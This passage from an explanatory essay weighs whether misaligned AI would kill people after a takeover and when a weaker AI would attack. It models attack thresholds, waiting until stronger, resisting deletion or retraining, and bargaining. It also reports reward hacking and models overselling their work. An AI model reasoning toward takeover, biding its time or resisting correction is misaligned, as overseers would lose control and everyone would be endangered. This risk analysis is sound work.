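In the rule above, *w* is measured against everything the agent could ever have, and an agent might not care about people on that scale. Suppose it can reach a billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. A billionth of its resources is then an entire galaxy. The agent might care about people enough to give up a star for them, or even a million stars, and still let them die for the sake of a galaxy. If it values human survival as much as *v* stars and can reach *N* stars in total, it spares people only if

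*v* > *c* × *N*

The larger the universe it can reach, the more it has to care.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each human death and can gain 1,000 units from each star. To this AI, 8 billion deaths would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. The reader thinks it would slow its expansion to avoid killing people. But if it could reach a billion galaxies, 8 million stars would be less than one part in ten trillion of the total. With linear values, it would let everyone die even at the low end of Christiano's range for what it would have to give up to spare them.

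This objection is weaker if each extra star matters less to the agent than the one before. If its utility is the logarithm of its resources, for example, losing a billionth of them lowers its utility by about a billionth of a unit whether it has one galaxy or a billion. Even a small, fixed concern for people could then be enough for it to leave them alive.

Greenblatt uses slight caring to mean that an agent really would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, even after learning what else those resources could do. People often care in this way. Even someone who mostly tries to maximize total welfare would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to acquire a galaxy. Greenblatt accepts that an agent that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to favor the people already using it. So the form of an agent's concern may matter as much as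 its strength. An agent that treats human lives as one more use for resources could replace them with a better use, but the size of the universe is much less relevant to an agent that treats existing people as having a claim to be left alone.

### Would the caring be of the right kind?

Training could make AI systems care about people at least slightly, because they learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating users well. It is harder to say how reliably training produces the intended goals. Christiano argues that preferences seem to form messily, so most minds probably don't have a single simple goal, and that there are many ways to care a little about the civilisation that created you. He thought the chance of slight caring could be as low as 50%, but not 10%. In the discussion of another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, Christiano added that humans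 are the only intelligent minds we have observed, and that they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of weaker creatures.

Another reader of Soares's post thinks AI systems might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that matter morally. Such a system would leave people alone because they were already there, and would do the same for intelligent octopuses. It wouldn't need any special fondness for humans, and it wouldn't create people if there weren't any.

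Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI could have some humanlike values without having all of ours at a low weight. It might have something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve nature, and still have no reason to want flourishing people. They give a similar answer to the hope that an AI would keep us because it found us fascinating, arguing that an AI that valued fascination could probably find or make something that fascinated it more.

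An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still preserve an altered version of it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people who want to conserve nature would remove agonizing parasites from it if they could. An AI's other preferences could similarly lead it to edit people into something it liked better. Or it might try to give people what they want and do it badly. The supplement's examples include granting every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction, governing people forever by the values of the 2020s, and deciding that nematode worms count as people.

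Christiano thinks this makes the target seem narrower than it is. If you try to help a creature and it tells you that it would regard your help as no better than murder, you would usually try something else. An AI could consult people without having a perfect theory of what is good for them. Soares replied that people might agree to each of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. But he also said the discussion had made him take more seriously the possibility that a misaligned AI would keep people alive but warp them.

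Many of the supplement's examples are reasons to expect a bad future, but not all of them are reasons to expect extinction. People would still be alive under an eternal government with the values of the 2020s. Only a very particular kind of caring would make people flourish, but a much wider range of motives would keep them alive. It is harder to say whether people survive if an AI edits humanity. If it replaced everyone with more agreeable successors, every human being might be dead even though something called humanity continued. Soares doesn't count an AI's optimized facsimile of us as survival, and Greenblatt also counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent.

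### Sparing people for the sake of others

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive in case someone else did care about them. It might meet distant civilisations, some of which might trade for living humans or treat it better for having spared its creators. The essay *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that sparing people could be worth a small sacrifice even if no such civilisation existed, as long as the AI couldn't rule one out. Keeping people alive also leaves the AI's options open, since killing everyone is irreversible. The AI might also suspect that it was in a simulation whose operators were testing how it treated people.

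According to the essay, the strength of this motive depends on how the AI makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act would cause, so it spares people only if it expects some benefit to result. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its act would be evidence of. It might spare people because it took restraint as a sign that it would get on well with other civilisations, or kill them because it took ruthlessness as a sign of success. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons in the same way. Such an AI might spare its creators because it would be better off in a universe where similar AIs spared theirs. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes strengthening the incentive by sending a message into space asking its recipients to favour AIs that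 have treated their creators well.

This is a fragile basis for human survival. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that a distant civilisation might have no way to check how people were doing, in which case an AI could save resources by killing them and faking the evidence. If AIs could inspect one another's workings, they would have less need for living humans as proof of good character. An AI could also store people's brain scans instead of keeping them alive. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell such scans to aliens, but doubts that this is what people mean when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone.

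The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 units of value per star doubts that enough aliens would regret the absence of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. Keeping humans alive would take very few resources, though, so Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of civilisations could be enough if each devoted a modest part of its resources to the purpose.

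### Impatience and competition

Christiano's estimate that an AI would lose almost nothing from a month's delay depends on the AI being patient. If it instead valued a result 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or about 0.9%, of the value of its plans. That is nearly 9 million times a billionth, the top of Christiano's range, and *w* would have to be larger in the same proportion for people to survive. Even an AI that discounted the future by only 0.0012% a year would lose about one part in a million from a month's delay, a thousand times the top of that range.

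Impatience has the opposite effect before a takeover. Greenblatt thinks that impatient systems would be less interested in taking over, especially if much of the value would be gone by the time they had finished, and more willing to accept deals with people. Some researchers have proposed making AI systems care only about the near future for similar reasons. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with no stake in the future has no reason to leave people anything to produce with. Short-sightedness could therefore make a takeover less likely but deadlier if it happened.

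Several AI systems that shared power might also be unable to wait. If they were competing to build industry as fast as possible, any one that slowed down to protect people could lose a substantial share of its resources to the others, even though they would lose almost nothing if they all slowed down together. They could agree to do so, but Greenblatt allows that they might fail to coordinate. He also thinks an AI might never get around to saving people. Human organisations are usually bad at acting on very minor priorities unrelated to their main work, although an AI managing an enormous industrial expansion might be better at it.

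### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combined these considerations into the most detailed published estimate of this kind. If misaligned AI systems take over, he thinks there is about a 25% chance that they cause human extinction, and he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. By extinction he means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts uploading as death unless the person consents or would be content with it on reflection. All his inputs are personal judgements, and he describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

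The largest input concerns industrial expansion. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems are at least slightly motivated to keep people alive at 85%. He gives a 20% chance that slight motivation would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or error. Slight caring would then exist and suffice with a probability of

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the systems care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, which would overcome most of those obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72% and leaves a 28% chance that the systems care too little or not at all. Because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, he ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%, but gives no calculation for this.

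| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Expected share of people it kills |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| A wish to kill people or to change them beyond recognition | 4% | Up to 8% |
| Killing to win power or secure it | 5% | About 25% |

Greenblatt gives the figures in the last row on the condition that expansion doesn't cause extinction. The 8% is his chance that a wish of this kind leads to many deaths, so it is an upper limit on the expected share. If we treat the causes as independent, the chance that humanity escapes extinction from all three is

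0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

The chance of extinction is therefore about 22%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. We can roughly recover that number as well. Leaving out the cases in which everyone dies, the three causes kill about 16%, 4% and 21% of people, and together they kill

1 − 0.84 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 36%

Expected deaths are then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

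A system that already has all the power it needs would not have to kill people to win or secure it. Without the row for such killings, Greenblatt's figures imply about an 18% chance of extinction.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% chance of slight caring. The reader who was sceptical about aliens shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%, with about 1% coming from preferences formed in training and most of the rest from trade with aliens. If we replace 85% with 12.5% and change nothing else, the chance that caring exists and is sufficient falls from 72% to about 11%. Greenblatt thinks that everyone would die if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive. On the reader's figure, then, most takeovers by systems that wanted to expand would end in extinction.

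Greenblatt has also revised his estimates. In a comment on Soares's post, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at two-thirds, which implies about a 33% chance of extinction after a takeover. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, which capped the chance of extinction at the same figure, and arrived at 25% in 2025.

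He doesn't think these differences should much affect what anyone does, because a takeover would be disastrous even if everyone survived. A commenter on Soares's post thought the differences matter more, arguing that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who tells them that death is almost certain needs good grounds.

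## When would attacking people serve a system that does not yet hold power?

An AI system that already holds all power has little to fear from people, but one that attacks before then could fail, and people would then probably delete it. Whether attacking makes sense for the system depends on its chance of winning, what it would gain, and what it can expect if it leaves people alone. An attack here means any attempt to seize power by force or deception, whether or not anyone dies.

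### The chance of success an attacker needs

Suppose that, by the agent's own goals, victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 and peaceful coexistence is worth *d*. If the agent wins with probability *p*, the expected utility of attacking is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

It therefore attacks only if *p* is greater than *d*. An agent that values peace at 0.9 needs a better than 90% chance of winning. But if an agent expects people to delete it next week, *d* is close to zero, and even a 5% chance could be enough.

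The value of peace to an agent depends on how much it gets under peace and how much more it wants. In the table, victory gives the agent all the world's resources and defeat gives it none. The first agent values every unit of resources equally. The second is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its share. It would rather have half the resources for certain than a 50% chance of all of them. The third wants 1% of the resources and has no use for more.

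| Agent's share in peacetime | Chance it needs if it values every unit equally | Chance it needs if it is averse to risk | Chance it needs if 1% satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than 0.1% | More than 3.2% | More than 10% |
| 1% | More than 1% | More than 10% | It never attacks |
| 10% | More than 10% | More than 32% | It never attacks |
| 50% | More than 50% | More than 71% | It never attacks |

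The first agent is dangerous even when weak, because by staying peaceful it will probably never get more than a small part of what it could win by attacking.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith divides the same decision into four parts: how satisfied the agent is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failure. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million. She would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 60, success at 80 after allowing for those drawbacks, and failure at 0. She would hack the system only if her chance of success were above 60/80, or 75%, so at 50% she doesn't. If failure means prison, which she values at −40, she would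 need a chance above 100/120, or about 83%.

A system can also wait until it is stronger before attacking. Suppose one that places little value on peace would have a 30% chance of winning now and a 90% chance in two years. Waiting is better unless the chance that people replace or retrain it in the meantime is more than two-thirds. A system that expects to stay in place therefore has a reason to behave well for now, while one that is about to be replaced may attack even if it will probably lose. A weak system may behave well either because it is content or because it is waiting.

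### How killing could help a system win

Paul Christiano thought it more plausible that killing people would help a weak system than a strong one. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he suggested that a weak system might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. It might also have no other reliable way to stop people from resisting. A very powerful system would have options that used fewer resources. Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious human interference to well under one in a billion.

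Soares also argues in the post that a system might attack people because those who built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people did not. He thinks killing people would be easier than detecting and stopping every attempt to build a rival, especially since people would try to evade the monitoring. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much energy compared with the people they were guarding. That is a good answer for a system with abundant machines, but a system that had only just begun to take over might not have them. It could still reduce the threat without killing everyone, by seizing the data centers and chip factories that a rival would need.

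People could also die in a war between AI systems. A lead of a few days could decide the war, so each side would be under more pressure to expand quickly and might take land, power stations and food supplies without regard for the people who depended on them. Christiano considered this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, this danger is smaller, but people would have no rival AI to help them against the winner.

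### Why a takeover need not aim at extinction

An agent that decides to seize power need not kill anyone. Suppose a bloodless takeover had a 60% chance of success, and killing everyone would make victory worth a tenth less to the agent because it would lose workers, knowledge or something else it wanted. The agent would choose to kill everyone only if this raised its chance of success above 0.6/0.9, or about 67%.

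Even an agent that gains by killing some people may gain nothing by killing the rest. Killing soldiers, or the engineers who could shut it down, might greatly improve its chances of taking power, while killing farmers on a remote island would make little difference.

An attempt to exterminate everyone could also make victory less likely. Many people will surrender if that lets them survive, but if they expect to die anyway, they have strong reason to destroy whatever the system wants. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, compare this to retreating armies burning their own crops. They suggest that people could prepare a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which might hurt an AI system far more than it hurt people.

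These points are weaker if the most effective weapon is one the system cannot stop after it has won, such as a disease that keeps spreading. A system that placed no value on people and had an easy way to kill everyone might also do so to remove a very small remaining threat.

### Barnett's argument for compromise

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI systems, argues that agents with different goals usually do better by compromising than by fighting. A takeover could fail, or somebody could expose the plan first, which becomes more likely the more allies it needs. AI systems much more productive than people could become far richer than them by selling their work legally. People's weakness would make them easy to defeat but also less of a threat. Barnett compares this with Jeff Bezos, who doesn't need to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his power.

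AI systems would also want protection from one another, so Barnett expects them to value secure property rights. Societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they would be next. An AI system might have a similar worry, since newer systems will eventually make it obsolete. Laws that protect people's savings and pensions could therefore survive even after human labor lost most of its value.

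The general idea is older than this debate. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting a winner-takes-all conflict. Barnett also draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, which attributes wars between rational opponents to failures of bargaining, because different values alone don't make fighting worthwhile.

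Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40% on average by fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. We can extend their example to stronger AI systems, assuming both sides value every unit of resources equally.

| AI's chance of winning | Share the AI expects from war | Share people expect from war | Most that people could keep in a deal |
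|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 20.8% |

A deal remains possible even when the AI is nearly certain to win, because both sides would rather divide the 20% of resources that war would destroy than lose it. But there is less to divide when war is less destructive for the winner. If war destroyed only 0.1% of resources and the AI was certain to win, people could keep at most 0.1% under a deal.

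Two sides can also fail to reach a deal that would benefit both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining theory of war to AI with broadly human capabilities and argues that two causes of failure are especially likely. First, each side could misjudge its chance of winning, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret. Second, credible commitments are difficult to make. An AI that expects to become much stronger can promise to accept today's terms, but people have reason to fear that it will demand more later. Salib and Goldstein note that people might then attack first, while they still could.

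The rule of law is also a less certain protection than Barnett suggests. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, replies that even if AI systems enforced property rights among themselves, they would not have to extend those rights to people. Human law gives animals only the protections that people choose to give them. A landowner who clears a rabbit warren does not worry that his own property is less secure, and AI systems might see taking human property the same way. Barnett can answer that people would already have legal rights and own most of the world's wealth at the start, so removing them might set a dangerous precedent. That risk is a reason for AI systems to hesitate, but they could still agree on a rule that protected every AI system and excluded people.

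Critics also argue that AI systems could obey the law while weak and then join forces to divide humanity's resources. Barnett doubts that they would form a single coalition against people, since their goals would differ from each other's too. He makes an exception for an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including all other AI systems. His argument is therefore strongest when several systems have roughly equal power and none can be sure of being on the winning side.

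### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, are less optimistic about what will happen under present law. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability that can reason strategically and have goals that partly conflict with people's. A company owns such a system, all its time, and anything it earns. If the system's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. A system that resisted would also face the police and the government, so it would have a reason to treat people in general as opponents.

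Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between people and AI, in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means any strategy that prevents people from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that any attack would aim to disempower or destroy the other side permanently, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs are illustrative and already account for the losses from fighting.

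| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by leaving them alone. If people leave it alone, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

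The result depends on the payoffs. If a successful surprise attack were worth only 2,500, an AI that expected peace would do better to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game also doesn't imply extinction, because an attack that left everyone alive but powerless would count as a complete success.

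Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects people to delete or retrain it. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only under some assumptions. Suppose people can make the AI work for them while treating it well enough that it gets a payoff of 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided victory is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people cannot give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. The AI might also suspect that people would withdraw the right later, because respecting it leaves them worse off.

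A contract in which each side promised not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the bargain. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading as long as they don't go to war. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

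The total does not discount later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is true only if the agent is patient enough. If the agent values each trade at δ times the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. With one trade a day, the agent must discount the future by less than about 20% a year, and with one a week, by less than about 3%. A less patient agent would attack no matter how long trade could continue.

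The model also fixes the value of victory at 5,000, however rich trade has made both sides. In reality, the winner could take much of that wealth. Trade protects people only if it has no known end. If the AI knew which trade would be the last, it would do better to attack before that trade, and people who expected this would attack sooner. A date after which the AI no longer needed anything from people could have the same effect.

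Even when the prospect of trade is valuable enough to make peace stable, mutual attack is stable too, because each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing AI systems that people intended to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general mechanism, but neither group in these cases could replace the other's workers with machines.

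Rights could also make an AI more dangerous, because it might spend years trading peacefully, use its profits to become overwhelmingly powerful, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They argue that rights would still reduce the risk overall, because a system of moderate power would otherwise attack almost at once. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that a system without rights would attack by default.

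### What it would take to buy cooperation

A company could make peace more attractive to a system without waiting for the law to change. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, September 2025) discusses rewarding a system for cooperating, for example with safe use of some computing power or a say in what happens to future copies of it. The company might not know what the system ultimately wants, but it could offer resources that serve many goals. It could also save a copy of the system and promise to reward it once people understood it better.

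The threshold can be used to estimate roughly what share of the world a system would accept in a deal instead of attacking. Suppose a system would have a 30% chance of winning and would get nothing without a deal. An agent that values every unit of resources equally would want at least 30% of the world. The risk-averse agent from the first table would accept 9%, because the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The agent that needs only 1% would accept 0.3%. If each agent thought there was only a 50% chance that people would keep their promise, these shares would rise to 60%, 36% and 0.6%.

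Trust is therefore important, and Carlsmith points out that common safety methods can damage it. Researchers test AI systems by giving them false information and fake opportunities to misbehave, so a system might reasonably take a genuine offer for another test. He suggests keeping a communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive the system. Other AI systems might also offer it a share of the proceeds for joining a takeover, and people would have to outbid them. Carlsmith is most optimistic about deals with systems that are not yet superintelligent and have short-term or easily satisfied goals. The systems that want the most resources have the strongest reason to attack, and people would also have to give them the most to satisfy them.

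### When victory becomes nearly certain

The main objection to relying on these incentives is that they weaken as AI becomes more capable. If *p* rises to 99.9%, an agent will attack even if it values peace at 0.99. Carlsmith's February essay explains that a system able to take over easily in many different ways no longer has to worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method, it can probably find another. It only has to prefer having taken over to its best peaceful alternative. Salib and Goldstein agree that neither the losses from war nor the benefits of trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. They write of such systems, "We are dead either way", but this goes further than their model, in which the AI could also win by disempowering people without killing them.

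A system's chance of winning depends on its opponents as well as its own abilities. Carlsmith notes that when the first superintelligence arrives, people would already have many slightly weaker AI systems to help them guard against it. But those systems could also join it or rebel separately, so he expects that people will probably still come to depend partly on AI systems choosing not to seize power. Salib and Goldstein argue that even an unreliable off-switch would help, since it would keep an attack risky. But a switch that worked one time in ten would still leave the AI with up to a 90% chance of winning, so it would deter only an agent that valued peace at 0.9 or more.

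Modest goals are not a complete safeguard either. In the table, the agent that needs only 1% of the world's resources never attacks because its share is assumed to be safe. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that people will eventually take that share away, peace is worth 0.98, and it attacks once its chance of winning exceeds 98%. But as the system becomes stronger, people become less able to take anything from it, so the value of peace also approaches 1.

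When an agent values peace almost as much as victory, a very small concern for people can be enough to keep it from attacking. Suppose victory is worth 1 to the agent, defeat 0 and peace 0.999, and it has a 99.99% chance of winning. It gains just under 0.001 by attacking, so it would hold back if it gave people's control over their future a weight of 0.001. An agent that wants as many resources as possible, and would have only 1% of them in peace, would need a weight of about 0.99.

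The concern has to cover people's control as well as their lives, because a highly capable system that objected only to killing could choose a takeover in which nobody died.

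## Can designers predict the goals of a system smarter than they are?

Whether a powerful system attacks people, and whether it spares them afterward, can depend on a goal to which it gives very little weight. Designers who wanted to rule out a catastrophe would therefore have to know the system's goals quite precisely before it gained any power. Some predictions about a much more intelligent being are easy, though nobody can foresee everything it will do.

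### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* considers a weak chess player trying to guess Garry Kasparov's next move. The weak player can only name the best move they can see, and would guess the same move for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position. But if they believe Kasparov is the better player, they can still predict that he is more likely to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns, but can be confident of reaching the airport. One commenter on the essay thought this was no more mysterious than predicting the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on.

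These predictions all depend on knowing the goal. The passenger has to know both that the driver knows the city and that the driver wants them to catch the flight. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) gives the example of an adult who may let a young child win at chess. A spectator who knows only that the adult is far stronger can't predict who will win.

We can put this in numbers. Suppose a player gets the result it is aiming for with probability *p*, and an observer thinks there is a probability *q* that it is trying to win and 1 − *q* that it is trying to lose. The chance that it wins is

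*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

If *p* is 99% and *q* is 90%, the chance is about 89%. If *q* is 50%, the chance is exactly 50% however strong the player is. Greater intelligence makes an agent's success easier to predict for someone who knows its goal, but doesn't help someone who has no idea what the goal is.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can give it the goal they intend, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Even if we know nothing about its final goals, we can predict some of its instrumental goals, because they serve almost any final goal.

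Competent design is difficult with present methods, because developers do not write a goal into a language model. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the model's score. Developers choose how the model is scored and can observe its behavior, but they do not choose the mechanism that produces the behavior, and any goal the model has is part of that mechanism.

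A language model first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing, so it learns human concepts and might also acquire something like human motives. But imitation is weak evidence that a model has such motives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, that a model playing a grizzled sea captain does not become one.

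Predictions based on instrumental goals become more reliable as systems become more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it achieve its final goal. But how far it would pursue those instrumental goals, and at whose expense, still depends on that final goal.

### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence does not always lead to good goals. If that is right, the goals of a superintelligence are harder to predict. To argue for the thesis, Bostrom first defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. A route-finding program, for example, is as useful for driving to a bank robbery as to a hospital.

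The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If so, a superintelligence could learn every fact about ethics and not be motivated to act on any of them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong, because a stronger desire might override any motivation that came from an agent's beliefs about ethics. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Such a man may be irrational but still brilliant at planning.

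A capable system's predictions are easier to anticipate than its goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, imagines training an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any method that works well will predict blue, grey or black, not plaid. Experience can correct a false belief about the sky, but no observation shows that a final goal is false, so two agents could agree about every fact and still have different goals.

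The orthogonality thesis has some exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and that an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, in which each combination is possible in some environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a co-author, later described one such case. A stronger AI captures an AI that wants only paperclips and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip it finds. The stronger AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive agrees to care about ecosystems instead.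 The captive changes its goal because doing so results in more paperclips.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. This claim refutes the view that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that unkindness is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then arguing as if they had shown likelihood, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

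*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values developed together. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so the paper considers it highly unrealistic that a superintelligence would turn Earth into paperclips. This argument is a good reason to doubt that real systems combine intelligence and goals at random. But an AI system's training depends on what its developers reward, which need not have much to do with human flourishing. If values come from the process that produced the intelligence, we have to look at that process to predict them.

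### Would a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon think the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a system with only this ability might be harmless. A chess program can play far better than any human with no information about anything outside the board. Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous only because it can also reason about its electricity supply and the people who control it. Müller and Cannon regard this wider reasoning as part of general intelligence, which in people also includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.

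Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the program can realise that it will lose if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its insight is arbitrary.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the program could consider such thoughts without accepting them. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence helps it reject what is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then sparing people is not better when the number of wins is the same either way. The program might understand that killing people violates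 the Ten Commandments, but its goal isn't to obey them. It judges any new goal by its current one, like the chess robot that would refuse to take up checkers.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they were, people might not survive. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though extinction might not involve harming anyone.

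Häggström's reply is convincing for an agent with one fixed final goal, but it is less clear that trained systems will have one. He suggests that people revise their goals so readily because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. A system trained into a mixture of conflicting motives might be in a similar position, and reflection could then change what it wanted. The result could be better or worse for people, depending on details of the mixture that nobody has measured. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goals moving through a space of possible goals until they settle. If they can settle in only a few places, designers wouldn't need to get the initial goals exactly right, as long as they knew which of those places are good for people and started the system close enough to one of them.

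### How training can produce an unintended goal

Developers can fail to get the goal they want in two ways. One is to reward the wrong thing. Thorstad recounts a 2017 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for seeing as few tomatoes in need of water as possible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. This earned the reward, but the researchers had wanted healthy tomatoes.

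A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Thorstad also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as a goal in itself, and when the researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, is harder to catch in advance than a misspecified reward. A careful reader might have noticed the loophole in the tomato rule, but the chest rule had no loophole, and an agent that pursues keys behaves well as long as collecting keys is a good way to open chests.

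Language model training is open to both kinds of error. When people rate a model's answers, the ratings reward whatever people like, including flattery. Even if every rating is accurate, a model with the goal of being helpful could earn the same ratings as one with the goal of getting people to say it is helpful. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a list of recent findings compiled by MIRI, the institute that Soares leads, includes a 2026 report by Greenblatt that current systems regularly "oversell their work" and stop early while claiming to have finished. We would expect this if training had rewarded work that looked good to the people or programs grading it.

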